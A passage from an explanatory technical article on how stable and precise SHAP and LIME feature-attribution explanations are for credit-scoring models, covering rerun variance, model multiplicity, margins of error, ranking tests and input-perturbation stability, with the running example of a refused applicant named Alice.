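| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

The threshold used for the top-three figures is easy to exceed. On German Credit it is 0.298, and replacing a single feature gives a distance of 0.5, so a pair exceeds the threshold whenever its top threes are not the same set. About 57% of pairs would do so even under the mildest random perturbation, so 49% is not more disagreement than the random model produces. Hwang and colleagues also chose the amount of perturbation to match the variation they saw in real explanations, and they present the comparison as descriptive rather than as a significance test.

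The percentages are still worrying as plain frequencies. On Give Me Some Credit, two runs on the same model and borrower produced different top three features about half the time, and often differed even on the most important one. Across all five runs, the top feature changed at least once for 67.7% of borrowers. CTE, a more careful way of choosing representative background rows, reduced this only to 62.0%.

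Using more background rows reduces the variation between runs. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top threes fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, it fell to zero when every run used all the training data. On German Credit, 9–13% of pairs for the neural networks still differed under that condition, most likely because of subset sampling. Larger backgrounds take more computing time, and explaining 9,000 borrowers once with only 100 rows took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

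Alice's application is a real but extreme case from German Credit. No two of her five runs had the same top three.

| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Ranks | Runs in top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings status | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account status | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
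| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

The typical applicant in that dataset had three features that each ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs. A lender that tested only typical applicants could miss cases like Alice's. She would also have learned more from the table than from either list, since it shows that none of the reasons was reliably among the top three.

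On German Credit and Diabetes, retraining the model generally changed explanations more than redrawing the background, while redrawing the background had the greater effect on the two large datasets. Different models are more likely to fit equally well when the dataset is small. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) compared SHAP explanations from several well-performing models on five datasets. They similarly found that agreement improved as the training data grew, and that explanations varied widely with fewer than 128 records. The background may also have mattered less on Diabetes because its 100 rows are almost a third of the training data, so two samples share many of the same people.

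Explanations were sometimes unstable even when the model made a confident prediction, as when it gave Alice a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. Hwang and colleagues compared explanations for confident predictions (probabilities below 10% or above 90%) with those for uncertain ones (40% to 60%). Explanations were generally less stable for the uncertain predictions, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset they were less stable for the confident predictions with several types of model.

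A likely reason is that the attributions must add up to the difference between a person's predicted risk and the background average. In this dataset, 6.7% of borrowers fell seriously behind on payments. If the average prediction is also about 6.7%, a confident prediction of 3% leaves less than four percentage points to divide among ten features. The attributions can then be so close together that a tiny error changes their order.

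### When perfect repeatability means little

In tests by Hwang and colleagues, the K-Means backgrounds described earlier made reruns agree better but often moved explanations further from those based on the full background. On Give Me Some Credit, the average Euclidean distance from the full-background explanations was 0.026 to 0.051, depending on the model, compared with 0.006 to 0.010 for random samples. The top three features differed from those in the full-background explanations in 78–90% of comparisons. The decision-tree result given earlier is the clearest evidence, because for some neural networks the runs being compared did not explain exactly the same output.

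K-Means is repeatable because it finds nearly the same groups each time. However, its representatives may not be real borrowers, because each one combines typical values from its group. A lender that compared only reruns would prefer K-Means and might never notice this.

Fixing the seed, as Alice's lender did in the earlier example, hides all variation, so a tester has to change the seed to see how much the result depends on the random draw. The tester also has to know which steps the seed controls, as the problem with Kernel SHAP's subset sampling shows. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording separate seeds for a network's initial weights, the order of its training data and its dropout, along with the software and hardware. A single general seed may not be enough to reproduce the model.

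Deterministic explainers make no random draws, so they get perfect repeatability scores even if every attribution is wrong. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) tested explainers on models that detect attacks on computer networks. SHAP with fixed settings, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's internal activity with that for a reference input, all scored exactly 1.0 for overlap between repeated runs.

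LIME makes random draws, but it also scored 1.0 in six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. El-Mahmoud and colleagues then changed how LIME generated variants so that they followed the rules of network traffic. For instance, a connection that did not use a certain protocol could no longer have that protocol's settings. The average score in those six cases fell to 0.575. Because the researchers changed both the sampling and the rules, it is unclear which mattered more, but the perfect scores evidently depended on how LIME generated its variants.

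### Equally good models with different reasons

Researchers use the terms "model multiplicity" and "Rashomon effect" for the existence of several equally good models. The second term comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four people give conflicting accounts of a crime. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review by Ganesh and colleagues, uses "multiplicity" for any difference in such models' behaviour that has real-world consequences. The models may make different predictions for the same person, or the same prediction for different reasons.

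Apicella and colleagues measured how much each random part of training contributes to variation in explanations. They trained sets of 100 neural networks, varying only the initial weights, only the order of the data, only the dropout, or all three. They compared explanations from networks of similar accuracy that predicted the same class for the same case. The explainers were deterministic, so any differences came from the models. On three tabular datasets, changing the initial weights generally reduced agreement on the top features more than changing the data order or the dropout. The differences were smaller on images, but those networks also had a different design, so the type of data may not be the reason.

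Müller and colleagues also trained networks that differed only in their initial weights. The networks' outputs were almost indistinguishable, but their explanations varied widely on most measures. The researchers conclude that nobody should expect an explanation of one model to be valid for another, however similarly the two perform.

Changing the type of model can have a larger effect. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared four tree-based models with logistic regression on 24 datasets, using only cases where all five made the same yes-or-no prediction. In 35.4% of comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' SHAP values was below 0.5. At least one of the top three features differed in 76.8%. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

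The mathematics explains part of this gap. In a linear model, the Shapley value of feature *j* is

$$\phi_j=w_j\,(x_j-\bar{x}_j)$$

where *w<sub>j</sub>* is the feature's weight and *x̄<sub>j</sub>* is its average in the background. No other feature appears in the formula. A tree-based model can make the effect of one feature depend on another, as in the earlier example where only debts and a missed payment together led to a refusal.

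Thackshanaramana argues that randomness in training explains none of the gap, because retraining XGBoost, a tree-based model, with new seeds gave identical explanations. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the new seeds probably produced the same model again. The study used XGBoost's default settings, which involve no random sampling. In the same study, 34.4% of comparisons between neural networks had a correlation below 0.5.

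The explainer may also account for some of the difference between model types. The exact algorithm used for the tree-based models gave the same result in ten runs, which Thackshanaramana takes as evidence that the disagreement is not sampling noise. But the logistic regression explanations were estimated using Kernel SHAP with 1,000 samples. The two algorithms may also handle absent features differently, in which case the study compared different quantities.

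A model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether retraining will change its explanations. Gan and colleagues trained models on different random splits of the same data and compared their overall rankings of features. The rankings were less stable than the predictions, and the researchers found no association between a model's accuracy and the stability of its rankings.

### Whether explanations should survive retraining

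In *Agree to Disagree* (2021), Watson and colleagues treat consistent explanations as a sign of a robust model. They argue that explanations should stay the same when developers change training details unrelated to the task, because users do not expect a small update to alter the reasons. It is reasonable to want this from a lender. Alice would be justified in feeling misled if she spent a year building up her savings because of a lender's explanation, and a routine update then made savings irrelevant.

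An explainer has not necessarily failed if its explanations change. Suppose again that two features are always equal in the data. One model uses only the first, *f* = *x*<sub>1</sub>, and its replacement uses only the second, *g* = *x*<sub>2</sub>. They make identical predictions for every real person. Marginal filling gives the full attribution to the first feature for *f* and to the second for *g*, and both explanations are correct. An explainer that gave the same answer for both would not show that the models use different features. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) links such differences to how faithful explanations are, but in this example the explanations differ because each is faithful to its own model.

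Conditional filling would give the two features equal credit in both models, because it evaluates models only on realistic combinations of features, where *f* and *g* always agree. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove more generally that if two models give the same output on every input that follows the domain's rules, an explainer that uses only such inputs will return the same explanation for both. A lender could therefore make explanations more consistent across similar models by changing what they measure, but here each explanation would then credit a feature its model doesn't use.

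Variation between reruns on a fixed model is measurement error, provided that the quantity being measured has not changed. Variation between retrained models also includes real differences in what they do, so a lender can't use a single figure that combines the two to decide whether to take more samples or look again at how it trains its models. Apicella and colleagues suggest reporting how much attributions vary across equally good models, or how often each feature ranks among the top features, and treating cases with strong disagreement as uncertain. This would help a lender that has yet to choose a model, but the reasons in Alice's notice must still describe the model used to refuse her. If the lender has since retrained that model and kept no copy, an auditor can't check the notice by explaining the new one.

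## How to calculate a margin of error for an explanation

Most explainers average many random draws. A lender can use the spread of the draws within a single run to estimate the random error in that average, and so how much the results would vary between reruns. The margin of error applies to one specific quantity, so the lender first has to choose the model, the output and the background data.

### The standard error of a sampled Shapley value

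A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, across all possible orders of adding the features. In the first worked example, adding low savings raised the applicant's risk by 0.15 when it came before loan size and by 0.25 when it came after. Each case occurs in half of all orders, so the Shapley value is 0.20.

When there are too many orders to try, a tester draws *n* of them at random and records the change Δ<sub>*k*</sub> each time. Her estimate is the average. The draws are independent, so the variance of their sum is *n* times the variance σ² of a single draw. Dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by *n*², which leaves σ²/*n*. She doesn't know σ, but she can use the standard deviation *s* of her own draws in its place:

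$$\hat\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Delta_k,\qquad s^2=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(\Delta_k-\hat\phi_i)^2,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

SE is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. If *n* is large, the estimate follows a normal distribution and lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true value in 95% of runs. The margin of error at 95% confidence is therefore 1.96 × SE. The changes for savings have a standard deviation of 0.05, so 100 random orders give a standard error of 0.005 and a margin of about ±0.01.

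### Whether two features are in the right order

Suppose a tester estimates two features at 0.12 and 0.10, using 100 independent samples for each, and both sets of samples have a standard deviation of 0.10. Each standard error is 0.10/√100 = 0.01. The variances of independent errors add up, so the margin for the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{0.01^2+0.01^2}=0.028$$

The difference is 0.02 ± 0.028, or −0.008 to 0.048. Since that range includes zero, the tester has not established which feature matters more.

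To find how many samples would bring the same difference to the 95% threshold, she sets the margin equal to 0.02 and solves for *n*:

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96}{0.02}\right)^2(0.10^2+0.10^2)\approx 193$$

But even if 0.02 is the true difference, a new estimate will fall below it about half the time, so with 193 samples each, she has only an even chance of establishing the order. For an 80% chance (80% power), she replaces 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, where 0.84 is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 80% of the time. That gives about 392 samples each.

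| Samples per feature | Margin for the difference | Chance of establishing the order if the true difference is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.028 | 29% |
| 193 | ±0.020 | 50% |
| 392 | ±0.014 | 80% |

If the true difference is only 0.01, she needs four times as many.

Checking whether the two features' intervals overlap is a poor shortcut. With 193 samples each, the intervals run from 0.106 to 0.134 and from 0.086 to 0.114, so they overlap even though the difference has just reached the threshold.

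The calculation also assumes separate draws for each feature. Many tools save time by using the same orders for all features, which makes their errors correlated. In the savings example, an order with savings before loan size gives changes of 0.15 for savings and 0.20 for loan size, and the reverse order gives 0.25 and 0.10. The difference is therefore either −0.05 or 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Treating the two changes as independent gives a standard deviation of 0.07, which makes the margin almost 30% too small. A tester who uses the same orders for both features should record the difference on each draw and calculate the standard error of those differences.

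### Including the error from background rows

Sampling the background adds a second error. A Shapley value against a whole background is the average of the Shapley values against each of its rows. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) use this property to measure the error. A tester can therefore calculate the attributions for each row separately and apply the same formula to their spread.

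In the earlier example of an evenly mixed loan portfolio, debts had an attribution of 0.5 against half the rows and 0 against the other half. A tester with a 60–40 sample of 100 rows got 0.20 instead of 0.25. Her 95% interval is 0.152 to 0.248, which just misses the true value. She did nothing wrong, since about 6% of samples are at least that uneven and a 95% interval should miss about one time in 20.

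With 16 features, calculating an exact Shapley value for one row takes 65,536 model outputs. Merrick and Taly's combined interval avoids this calculation. On each draw, the tester picks a row and an order at random and records a single change in the output, which takes two model outputs. The spread of these changes reflects both sources of error. In the example, the change for debts is 1 in a quarter of draws and 0 in the rest, so 100 draws give a margin of ±0.085, compared with ±0.049 for 100 rows with exact Shapley values. The combined method needs about three times as many draws for the same precision, but with many features each draw takes thousands of times fewer model outputs.

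Merrick and Taly applied intervals of this kind to a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. With 100 background rows, the hour of the day had an attribution of −10 rentals, with an interval of −36 to 15, and the working-day feature had an attribution of 8, with an interval of −1 to 12. Both intervals included zero, so neither sign was certain. With the full test set, the intervals narrowed to 0.0 to 5.1 for the hour and 0.6 to 2.0 for the working day, so the first estimate for the hour probably had the wrong sign.

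Even the narrower interval could mislead a reader about the hour feature. The hour had the largest attribution of any feature in comparisons with more than 60% of individual rows, but its positive and negative values nearly cancelled out in the average. A margin of error describes how precisely the tester knows the average, which can still be a poor summary of the individual values. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread across rows as well.

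### Variance estimates for Kernel SHAP

The simple formula does not apply to Kernel SHAP, because Kernel SHAP fits all the attributions together and doesn't produce a separate list of changes for each feature. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) gives two ways to estimate the error.

The first solution changes the estimator. The fit depends on two averages: how often each pair of features appears together in a subset, and how the output varies with each feature's presence. Standard Kernel SHAP estimates both from the same sample and then inverts a matrix, which makes the error hard to derive. But the first average depends only on the known sampling probabilities, so the tester can calculate it exactly. The second is an ordinary average, so the tester can use its variance to calculate a standard error for each attribution. This estimator is also provably unbiased.

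However, it is slow. To reach the same accuracy as the standard version, it needed about 30 times as many samples on census income data and almost 1,300 times as many on German Credit. Covert and Lee also found that the standard version had negligible bias in practice, so they recommend keeping it and estimating its error from small batches. If *m* is the number of subsets in a batch and *n* the number in the whole run, then

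$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_n)\approx\frac{m}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_m)$$

Suppose a run of 1,000 subsets is split into 20 batches of 50, and the 20 batch estimates for savings have a standard deviation of 0.045. The standard error for the whole run is then 0.045 × √(50/1,000), or about 0.01. The formula assumes that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, which Covert and Lee observed in experiments but could not prove.

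Covert and Lee also use the standard errors to decide when to stop sampling. They stop when the largest standard error is below a chosen share, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. In the three-feature example, where attributions ran from −0.05 to 0.20, sampling would stop at a standard error of 0.0025. That is precise enough for a bar chart, but not for ranking two features whose attributions differ by 0.003. Covert and Lee made sampling about nine times faster on average by pairing each subset with its complement, the features it leaves out.

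Their intervals treat the model's average output for each subset as known, so they leave out the error from sampling background rows. That error can matter more than the error they include. Hwang and colleagues' runs on Give Me Some Credit covered every subset, so such an interval would have had zero width, yet the top three features still changed about half the time.

### Bayesian intervals for LIME and SHAP

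Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, treat an explanation as an unknown quantity with a probability distribution. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, fit the same weighted linear formula as LIME and Kernel SHAP, but add an error term and assume almost nothing beforehand about its size. They give each attribution a 95% credible interval, a range that has a 95% probability of containing the attribution if the statistical model is right. The interval is centred on the ordinary LIME or Kernel SHAP attribution, so the lender gets the interval without changing its explanation.

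One example uses records of criminal defendants. With 100 random variants of one case, the intervals overlapped, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. With 2,000 variants, the intervals were narrow enough to make it clear that the most important feature was that the defendant was female. Ordinary LIME gave contradictory attributions at the two sample sizes, with no warning that the first set was unreliable.

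A tester can also use a small first run to estimate how many more variants she needs:

$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/z)^2}-S$$

*S* is the number of variants so far, *s*² is the weighted average squared error of the linear fit, and π̄ is the average weight that LIME gives a variant based on its closeness to the applicant. At 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. In the formula, *W* is the half-width of the interval, which is the margin of error, although Slack and colleagues call it the width. With 200 variants, *s*² = 0.01, π̄ = 0.5 and a target margin of 0.02, the tester needs about 570 more variants. If she entered the full width of 0.04, she would conclude that she already had enough.

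BayesLIME also reports how badly the linear formula fits the model, a problem that adding variants does not reduce. Suppose a model's output is *x*², the applicant has *x* = 0.2, and LIME draws variants evenly between 0 and 2 with equal weights. The true slope at 0.2 is 0.4, but the best straight line over the whole range has a slope of 2. After 10,000 variants, the interval is about 2 ± 0.01, which is accurate for the line but very misleading about the model near this applicant. The only warning is the typical error of the fit, which stays at about 0.3 however many variants the tester adds. A poor fit is less worrying for BayesSHAP, because it shows that features have joint effects, which Shapley values divide among the features by design.

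Newer methods choose the variants more carefully. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) presents a method that picks variants that are close to the applicant and should reduce the uncertainty most. The method's guarantees assume that the model is linear near the applicant, apart from random noise. If the model curves there, the best-fitting line depends on which variants are chosen, so a method that reaches a narrow interval sooner may be estimating a slightly different quantity.

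### Testing the top of the list

People usually act on a ranking of features and ignore the importance scores behind it. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) develops tests for the ranking itself. These tests have to account for the tester choosing which feature to test after seeing the results.

Suppose two features have equal Shapley values. If a tester decides in advance to test whether the first feature's value is higher, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, she has a 5% chance of a false positive. If she instead tests whichever feature has the higher estimate, the chance doubles to 10%, because either feature can produce a false positive.

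Goldwasser and Hooker correct for this by calculating probabilities only over the cases in which the apparent winner wins. Let *x*<sub>1</sub> be the winner's score, *x<sub>j</sub>* a rival's, and σ<sub>1</sub> and σ<sub>*j*</sub> their standard errors. The p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the winner is really no better than the rival, is

$$p_{1j}=\frac{1-\Phi\!\left(\dfrac{x_1-\bar\mu}{\bar\sigma}\right)}{1-\Phi\!\left(\dfrac{\bar\eta-\bar\mu}{\bar\sigma}\right)},\qquad \bar\mu=\frac{\sigma_j^2x_1+\sigma_1^2x_j}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_j^2},\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\frac{\sigma_1^4}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_j^2}$$

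Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If the two features were equal, the winner's score would vary around μ̄ with standard deviation σ̄. The cut-off η̄ is the score the winner needed, the higher of μ̄ and the best score among the other features. The denominator therefore restricts the calculation to cases where that feature won.

For the features at 0.12 and 0.10, μ̄ is 0.11 and σ̄ is 0.0071. If all other features score below 0.11, the numerator is 0.079, the denominator is 0.5 and the p-value is 0.157. An uncorrected one-sided test would give 0.079, so a tester using a 10% significance level would wrongly treat the order as established.

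The tester repeats the calculation for every rival and keeps the largest p-value. If the standard errors are equal, the largest p-value always comes from the runner-up, and the test becomes the ordinary two-sided comparison between the top two features. The test needs no correction for the number of features, because the winner has to pass every comparison.

Two procedures extend this test to the top-*k* features. One tests the first feature against all those below it, then the second, and so on, until a test fails, and returns the number of places verified at the chosen level. The other tests whether the top group contains the right *k* features, in any order, for a *k* the tester fixes beforehand. Suppose four features score 0.12, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.03, each with a standard error of 0.01. The first procedure verifies no places, while the second easily confirms the top three. For a refusal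 notice with three reasons, the second result is probably more useful, because the lender's main duty is to include every principal reason.

Goldwasser and Hooker checked the procedures on neural networks for five datasets. They explained 30 cases from each dataset 50 times, using both Kernel SHAP and the simpler method of sampling orders. The error rate never exceeded the chosen limit, even for the worst of the 30 cases. They took the most common answer across runs as the correct one, so the experiment could not detect an error shared by every run.

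On German Credit, with the default number of samples for Kernel SHAP, the 5% test could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of applicants. These rankings used absolute values, so a lender preparing a refusal notice would have to repeat the test with signed attributions.

### Sampling until the ranking is settled

Adding samples after a failed test and testing again until it succeeds makes a false positive more likely, because each test is another chance to get one. With ten evenly spaced tests, each at the 5% level, the overall chance of a false positive is about 19%.

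Goldwasser and Hooker offer two ways to keep sampling. SPRT-SHAP uses the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. After every 1,000 samples, it compares how probable the data is if the winner really is ahead with how probable it is if the winner is not. It stops when the ratio reaches a threshold, which was 8 in their experiments for a 10% error limit. StableSHAP starts with 100 samples per feature. When it cannot separate two features, it discards their samples and draws a larger fresh set, using the sample-size formula above. Features that are far ahead or far behind need no more samples, which saves computation.

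Both guarantees are weaker than they look for features that are nearly tied. Wald's proof covers two hypotheses that the tester fixes beforehand, but SPRT-SHAP fits one of them to the data at each check. StableSHAP's fresh samples make each test independent of the last, but repeated testing still creates more chances for a false positive. Five independent tests of two equal features at the 5% level have a 23% chance of at least one false positive. The caps on sampling reduce the problem by limiting the number of tests.

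In the experiments, StableSHAP's highest error rates were 10% at the 10% limit and 20% at the 20% limit. SPRT-SHAP made no errors at the 10% limit, but it usually failed to determine the order of the top five features. Both sets of results exclude cases in which the method seldom reached an answer, which is where near-ties are most likely.

The tests assume that the scores are independent, normally distributed and unbiased, and that the tester knows their standard errors. Kernel SHAP scores are not independent because they always add up to the same total, so if one is too high, others must be too low. The effect is usually small. With 16 features of equal variance, the average correlation between two errors is −1/15. Goldwasser and Hooker considered a test that allows for correlation but rejected it because it relies on a strong assumption that nobody can check.

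For LIME, researchers adapted an existing method that adds random variants until each selected feature clearly ranks above the next. LIME generates new data every time it selects a feature, so they divided the permitted error among the selections. With the limit set at 20%, the highest error rate was 8%, but on two of the five datasets the method could not reliably rank the top five features. If a method cannot determine an order, a lender can still report that the features are too close to rank, which is more informative than an arbitrary order.

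### What a bootstrap measures

A bootstrap estimates error by repeatedly drawing samples, with replacement, from the existing data and redoing the calculation on each. The error it captures depends on what the tester resamples. For Kernel SHAP, Goldwasser and Hooker resampled the feature subsets 250 times and refitted the linear formula each time, without needing new model outputs. They preferred the bootstrap to Covert and Lee's variance estimate because it was more stable, but both methods cover the same source of error.

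Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, resample the training records instead. For each new sample, they retrain the model, calculate SHAP values for the records left out of that sample, and add up each feature's absolute values. Their score for a feature is

$$\mathrm{RoSHAP}=(1-P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}$$

where *P*<sub>0</sub> is the share of runs in which the feature's total is zero, *m* is the median of the other totals and *s* is the standard deviation across runs. A feature with a median of 40 and a standard deviation of 10 scores 160 if it is active in every run. With a standard deviation of 20, it scores 80.

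One test of RoSHAP used simulated data with 1,000 features, only ten of which had any real connection to the outcome. A single SHAP run placed four of the ten in its top 12 and gave no weight to the strongest feature. RoSHAP placed eight in its top 12, whether it used 1,000 runs or ten. Its scores were less consistent than its ranks, and one feature scored 339 with 1,000 runs but 780 with ten.

Xiang and colleagues justify using few runs with a theorem that a feature's total is approximately normal and so can be described by its centre and spread. The theorem requires that records contribute independently and that no small group of them dominates the total. The second condition failed on a leukaemia dataset with 72 patients and 7,129 genetic measurements, where they used 500 runs and estimated the full distribution instead. Independence is doubtful more generally, because all the records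 in a run share one retrained model. If two features are near-duplicates and each model uses only one of them, each feature's total will be large in some runs and close to zero in others, so it will not be approximately normal.

RoSHAP helps a developer find features that stay important when the training data changes. It does not provide a margin of error for Alice's reasons, because it combines results from many applicants and many models.

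### One decision or a whole population

Some intervals describe a population rather than a particular model. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) defines a feature's importance as its average contribution to the accuracy of the best possible predictions for a population. Its interval adds the variance from having only *n* observations to the variance from sampling feature subsets. Sampling more subsets reduces only the second variance, so sampling many times more subsets than there are observations does little to narrow the interval.

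One study used 4,000 intensive care records to test which of 37 features help predict death in hospital. Measures of consciousness ranked highest, but the intervals were wide. The study's rankings from decision trees and from neural networks had a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.37 when features were ranked by average absolute SHAP values. Closer agreement is to be expected, because the study used both models to estimate the same fact about patients, whereas each set of SHAP values described its own model.

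Williamson and Feng write that valid inference about this kind of importance for a single observation appears "difficult, if not impossible". A margin of error for Alice's explanation is still possible, because a tester can query the lender's model about Alice's application as often as needed to make the sampling error as small as she wants. But the tester cannot observe many people identical to Alice to learn how much each feature really helps predict whether such a person will repay.

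*Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2020) provides another population measure. It takes the share of variation that a linear regression explains and divides it among the features. The paper uses this measure to compare Australian house prices in 2019 and 2020. A lender could use such methods to show that savings matter for applicants in general, but a narrow interval for that claim does not show whether savings were among Alice's principal reasons.

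### A budget of errors

Measurement laboratories draw up an error budget, which lists every source of error with an estimate of its size. A similar list for explanations shows how much error a single margin can leave out.

| Interval or test | Sampled subsets or variants | Sampled background rows | Choice of background | Retraining | Implementation | Error in the method itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
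| Rows and orders drawn together | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Kernel SHAP batches or bootstrap | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| BayesLIME and BayesSHAP | Yes | No | No | No | No | Poor fit shown separately |
| Ranking tests | Yes | Only if the standard errors include it | No | No | No | No |
| RoSHAP | If redrawn in each run | If redrawn in each run | No | New training data only | No | No |
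| Population importance | Yes | Not used | Not used | Limited data only | No | No |

If the random errors are independent, the tester adds the squares of their standard errors and takes the square root. Suppose the standard error is 0.01 from sampling orders and 0.02 from sampling background rows. The total is √(0.01² + 0.02²) = 0.022, and the margin is ±0.044. Counting only the error from sampling orders would give ±0.020. Using four times as many orders would reduce the full margin only to ±0.040, while using four times as many rows would reduce it to ±0.028.

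The margin of error should include variation from retraining only if the lender makes a claim about future models, for example by telling Alice that more savings would help her next year. The margin for the reasons given in her notice should leave this variation out, because the retrained models had no part in the decision.

The choice of background does not belong in the sum because it is a decision, not a random draw. In another of their examples, Merrick and Taly explained why a model had rejected a high-income borrower. Comparing her with all applicants gave her debt-to-income ratio an attribution of 0.00, while comparing her with accepted applicants gave 0.03. The margins were at most ±0.0007, so changing the background moved the result by about 40 times the margin. If two backgrounds are equally defensible, a lender should report both results.

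These formulas don't account for implementation mistakes either. If the software swaps two columns or explains the wrong output, it will do so on every draw, and more draws will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. A tester using her own software might notice the mistake. But if she used the same method, she would repeat any error in the method itself, such as LIME's use of a straight line to approximate a curve.

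## Stability when the input changes slightly

A margin of error applies to one application as the applicant submitted it. But applications contain rounding and small mistakes, and a lender receives many that are nearly identical. If Alice's lender corrected her income by $10 and still refused her, she would expect the reasons to stay the same. Several researchers have tested for this by changing the input slightly, generating a new explanation and measuring how much it differs from the first.

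### The largest change nearby

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that an explanation of one case should also hold for cases very close to it. Their measure is the local Lipschitz estimate, named after the mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{0<\|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

Here *e*(*x*) is the list of attributions for the input *x*, and *x*′ is any other input within a distance ε of *x*. The double bars stand for straight-line distance. The estimate is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input, within that distance of *x*.

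Suppose a decision tree has a single split, which adds 0.3 to an applicant's risk if her debts exceed half her income. Against a background borrower with low debts, an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.49 gets an attribution of 0, and one with a ratio of 0.51 gets 0.3. Dividing the difference in attribution by the difference in debt ratio gives 0.3/0.02 = 15 for this pair. When the applicant at 0.49 is compared with applicants just above 0.50, the result approaches 0.3/0.01 = 30. An applicant's maximum grows without limit as her debt ratio approaches 0.50.

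In tests by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring inputs. Gradient methods also gave unstable explanations. An almost invisible change to one photograph of a dog moved the model's probability for the correct breed only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map looked very different. Some features, such as housing status, cannot change by small amounts, so for data with such features the researchers compared only real records that were close to each other.

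### Why two testers get different values

The value of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's estimate depends on the units of the input, although they call it "unitless". The table repeats the example with the debt ratio as a fraction and as a percentage, using ε = 0.1, as in their experiments.

| Unit of the debt ratio | Change in input | Result for this pair | Largest result within 0.1 of the first applicant |
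|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction (0.49 and 0.51) | 0.02 | 15 | Just under 30 |
| Percentage (49 and 51) | 2 | 0.15 | 0 |

The last figure is 0 because a radius of 0.1 percentage points does not reach the split. One tester would therefore report severe instability and another perfect stability for the same explainer, model and applicant.

A common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, but the lender and the auditor may calculate that from different data. If debt ratios have a standard deviation of 0.2 in the lender's records and 0.1 in the auditor's sample, the same pair gives 3 for the lender and 1.5 for the auditor. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal, and they use the estimate only to compare explainers. This comparison is reasonable if every explainer is tested with the same inputs, scaling and search.

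A tester can't check every nearby input, so she tries a limited number and reports the largest result. The true maximum is at least that large and may be much larger. Suppose she draws debt ratios at random between 0.39 and 0.59 and compares each with the applicant at 0.49. Only draws between 0.500 and 0.502, which make up 1% of the range, give a result above 25. She has a 33% chance of finding one with 40 draws and an 87% chance with 200. The search is harder with 16 features, because a random draw that lands just across a split is usually also far from the applicant in other features.

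Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used 200 evaluations per case for most explainers but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. Their search chose each new input based on earlier results, which is more efficient than drawing inputs at random but still gives only a lower bound on instability. They concluded that LIME and SHAP were less stable than gradient methods. The smaller budget can't explain this result, because fewer evaluations would make LIME and SHAP look more stable.

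Sampling noise might explain part of the measured instability, since LIME and sampled SHAP can give different attributions even for an unchanged input. If noise changes the attributions by 0.01 and the inputs are 0.001 apart, the ratio of attribution change to input change is 10 from noise alone. The reported maximum can then exceed the true one. A tester can find out how much noise contributes by rerunning the explainer on the original input.

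### Measuring relative change

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, replace the distances with percentage changes. Their relative input stability is

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)}\right\|}{\max\!\left(\left\|\dfrac{x-x'}{x}\right\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

The divisions inside the bars are done feature by feature, and ε<sub>min</sub> is a tiny floor that prevents division by zero when the input barely changes. A higher value means a less stable explanation, despite the name.

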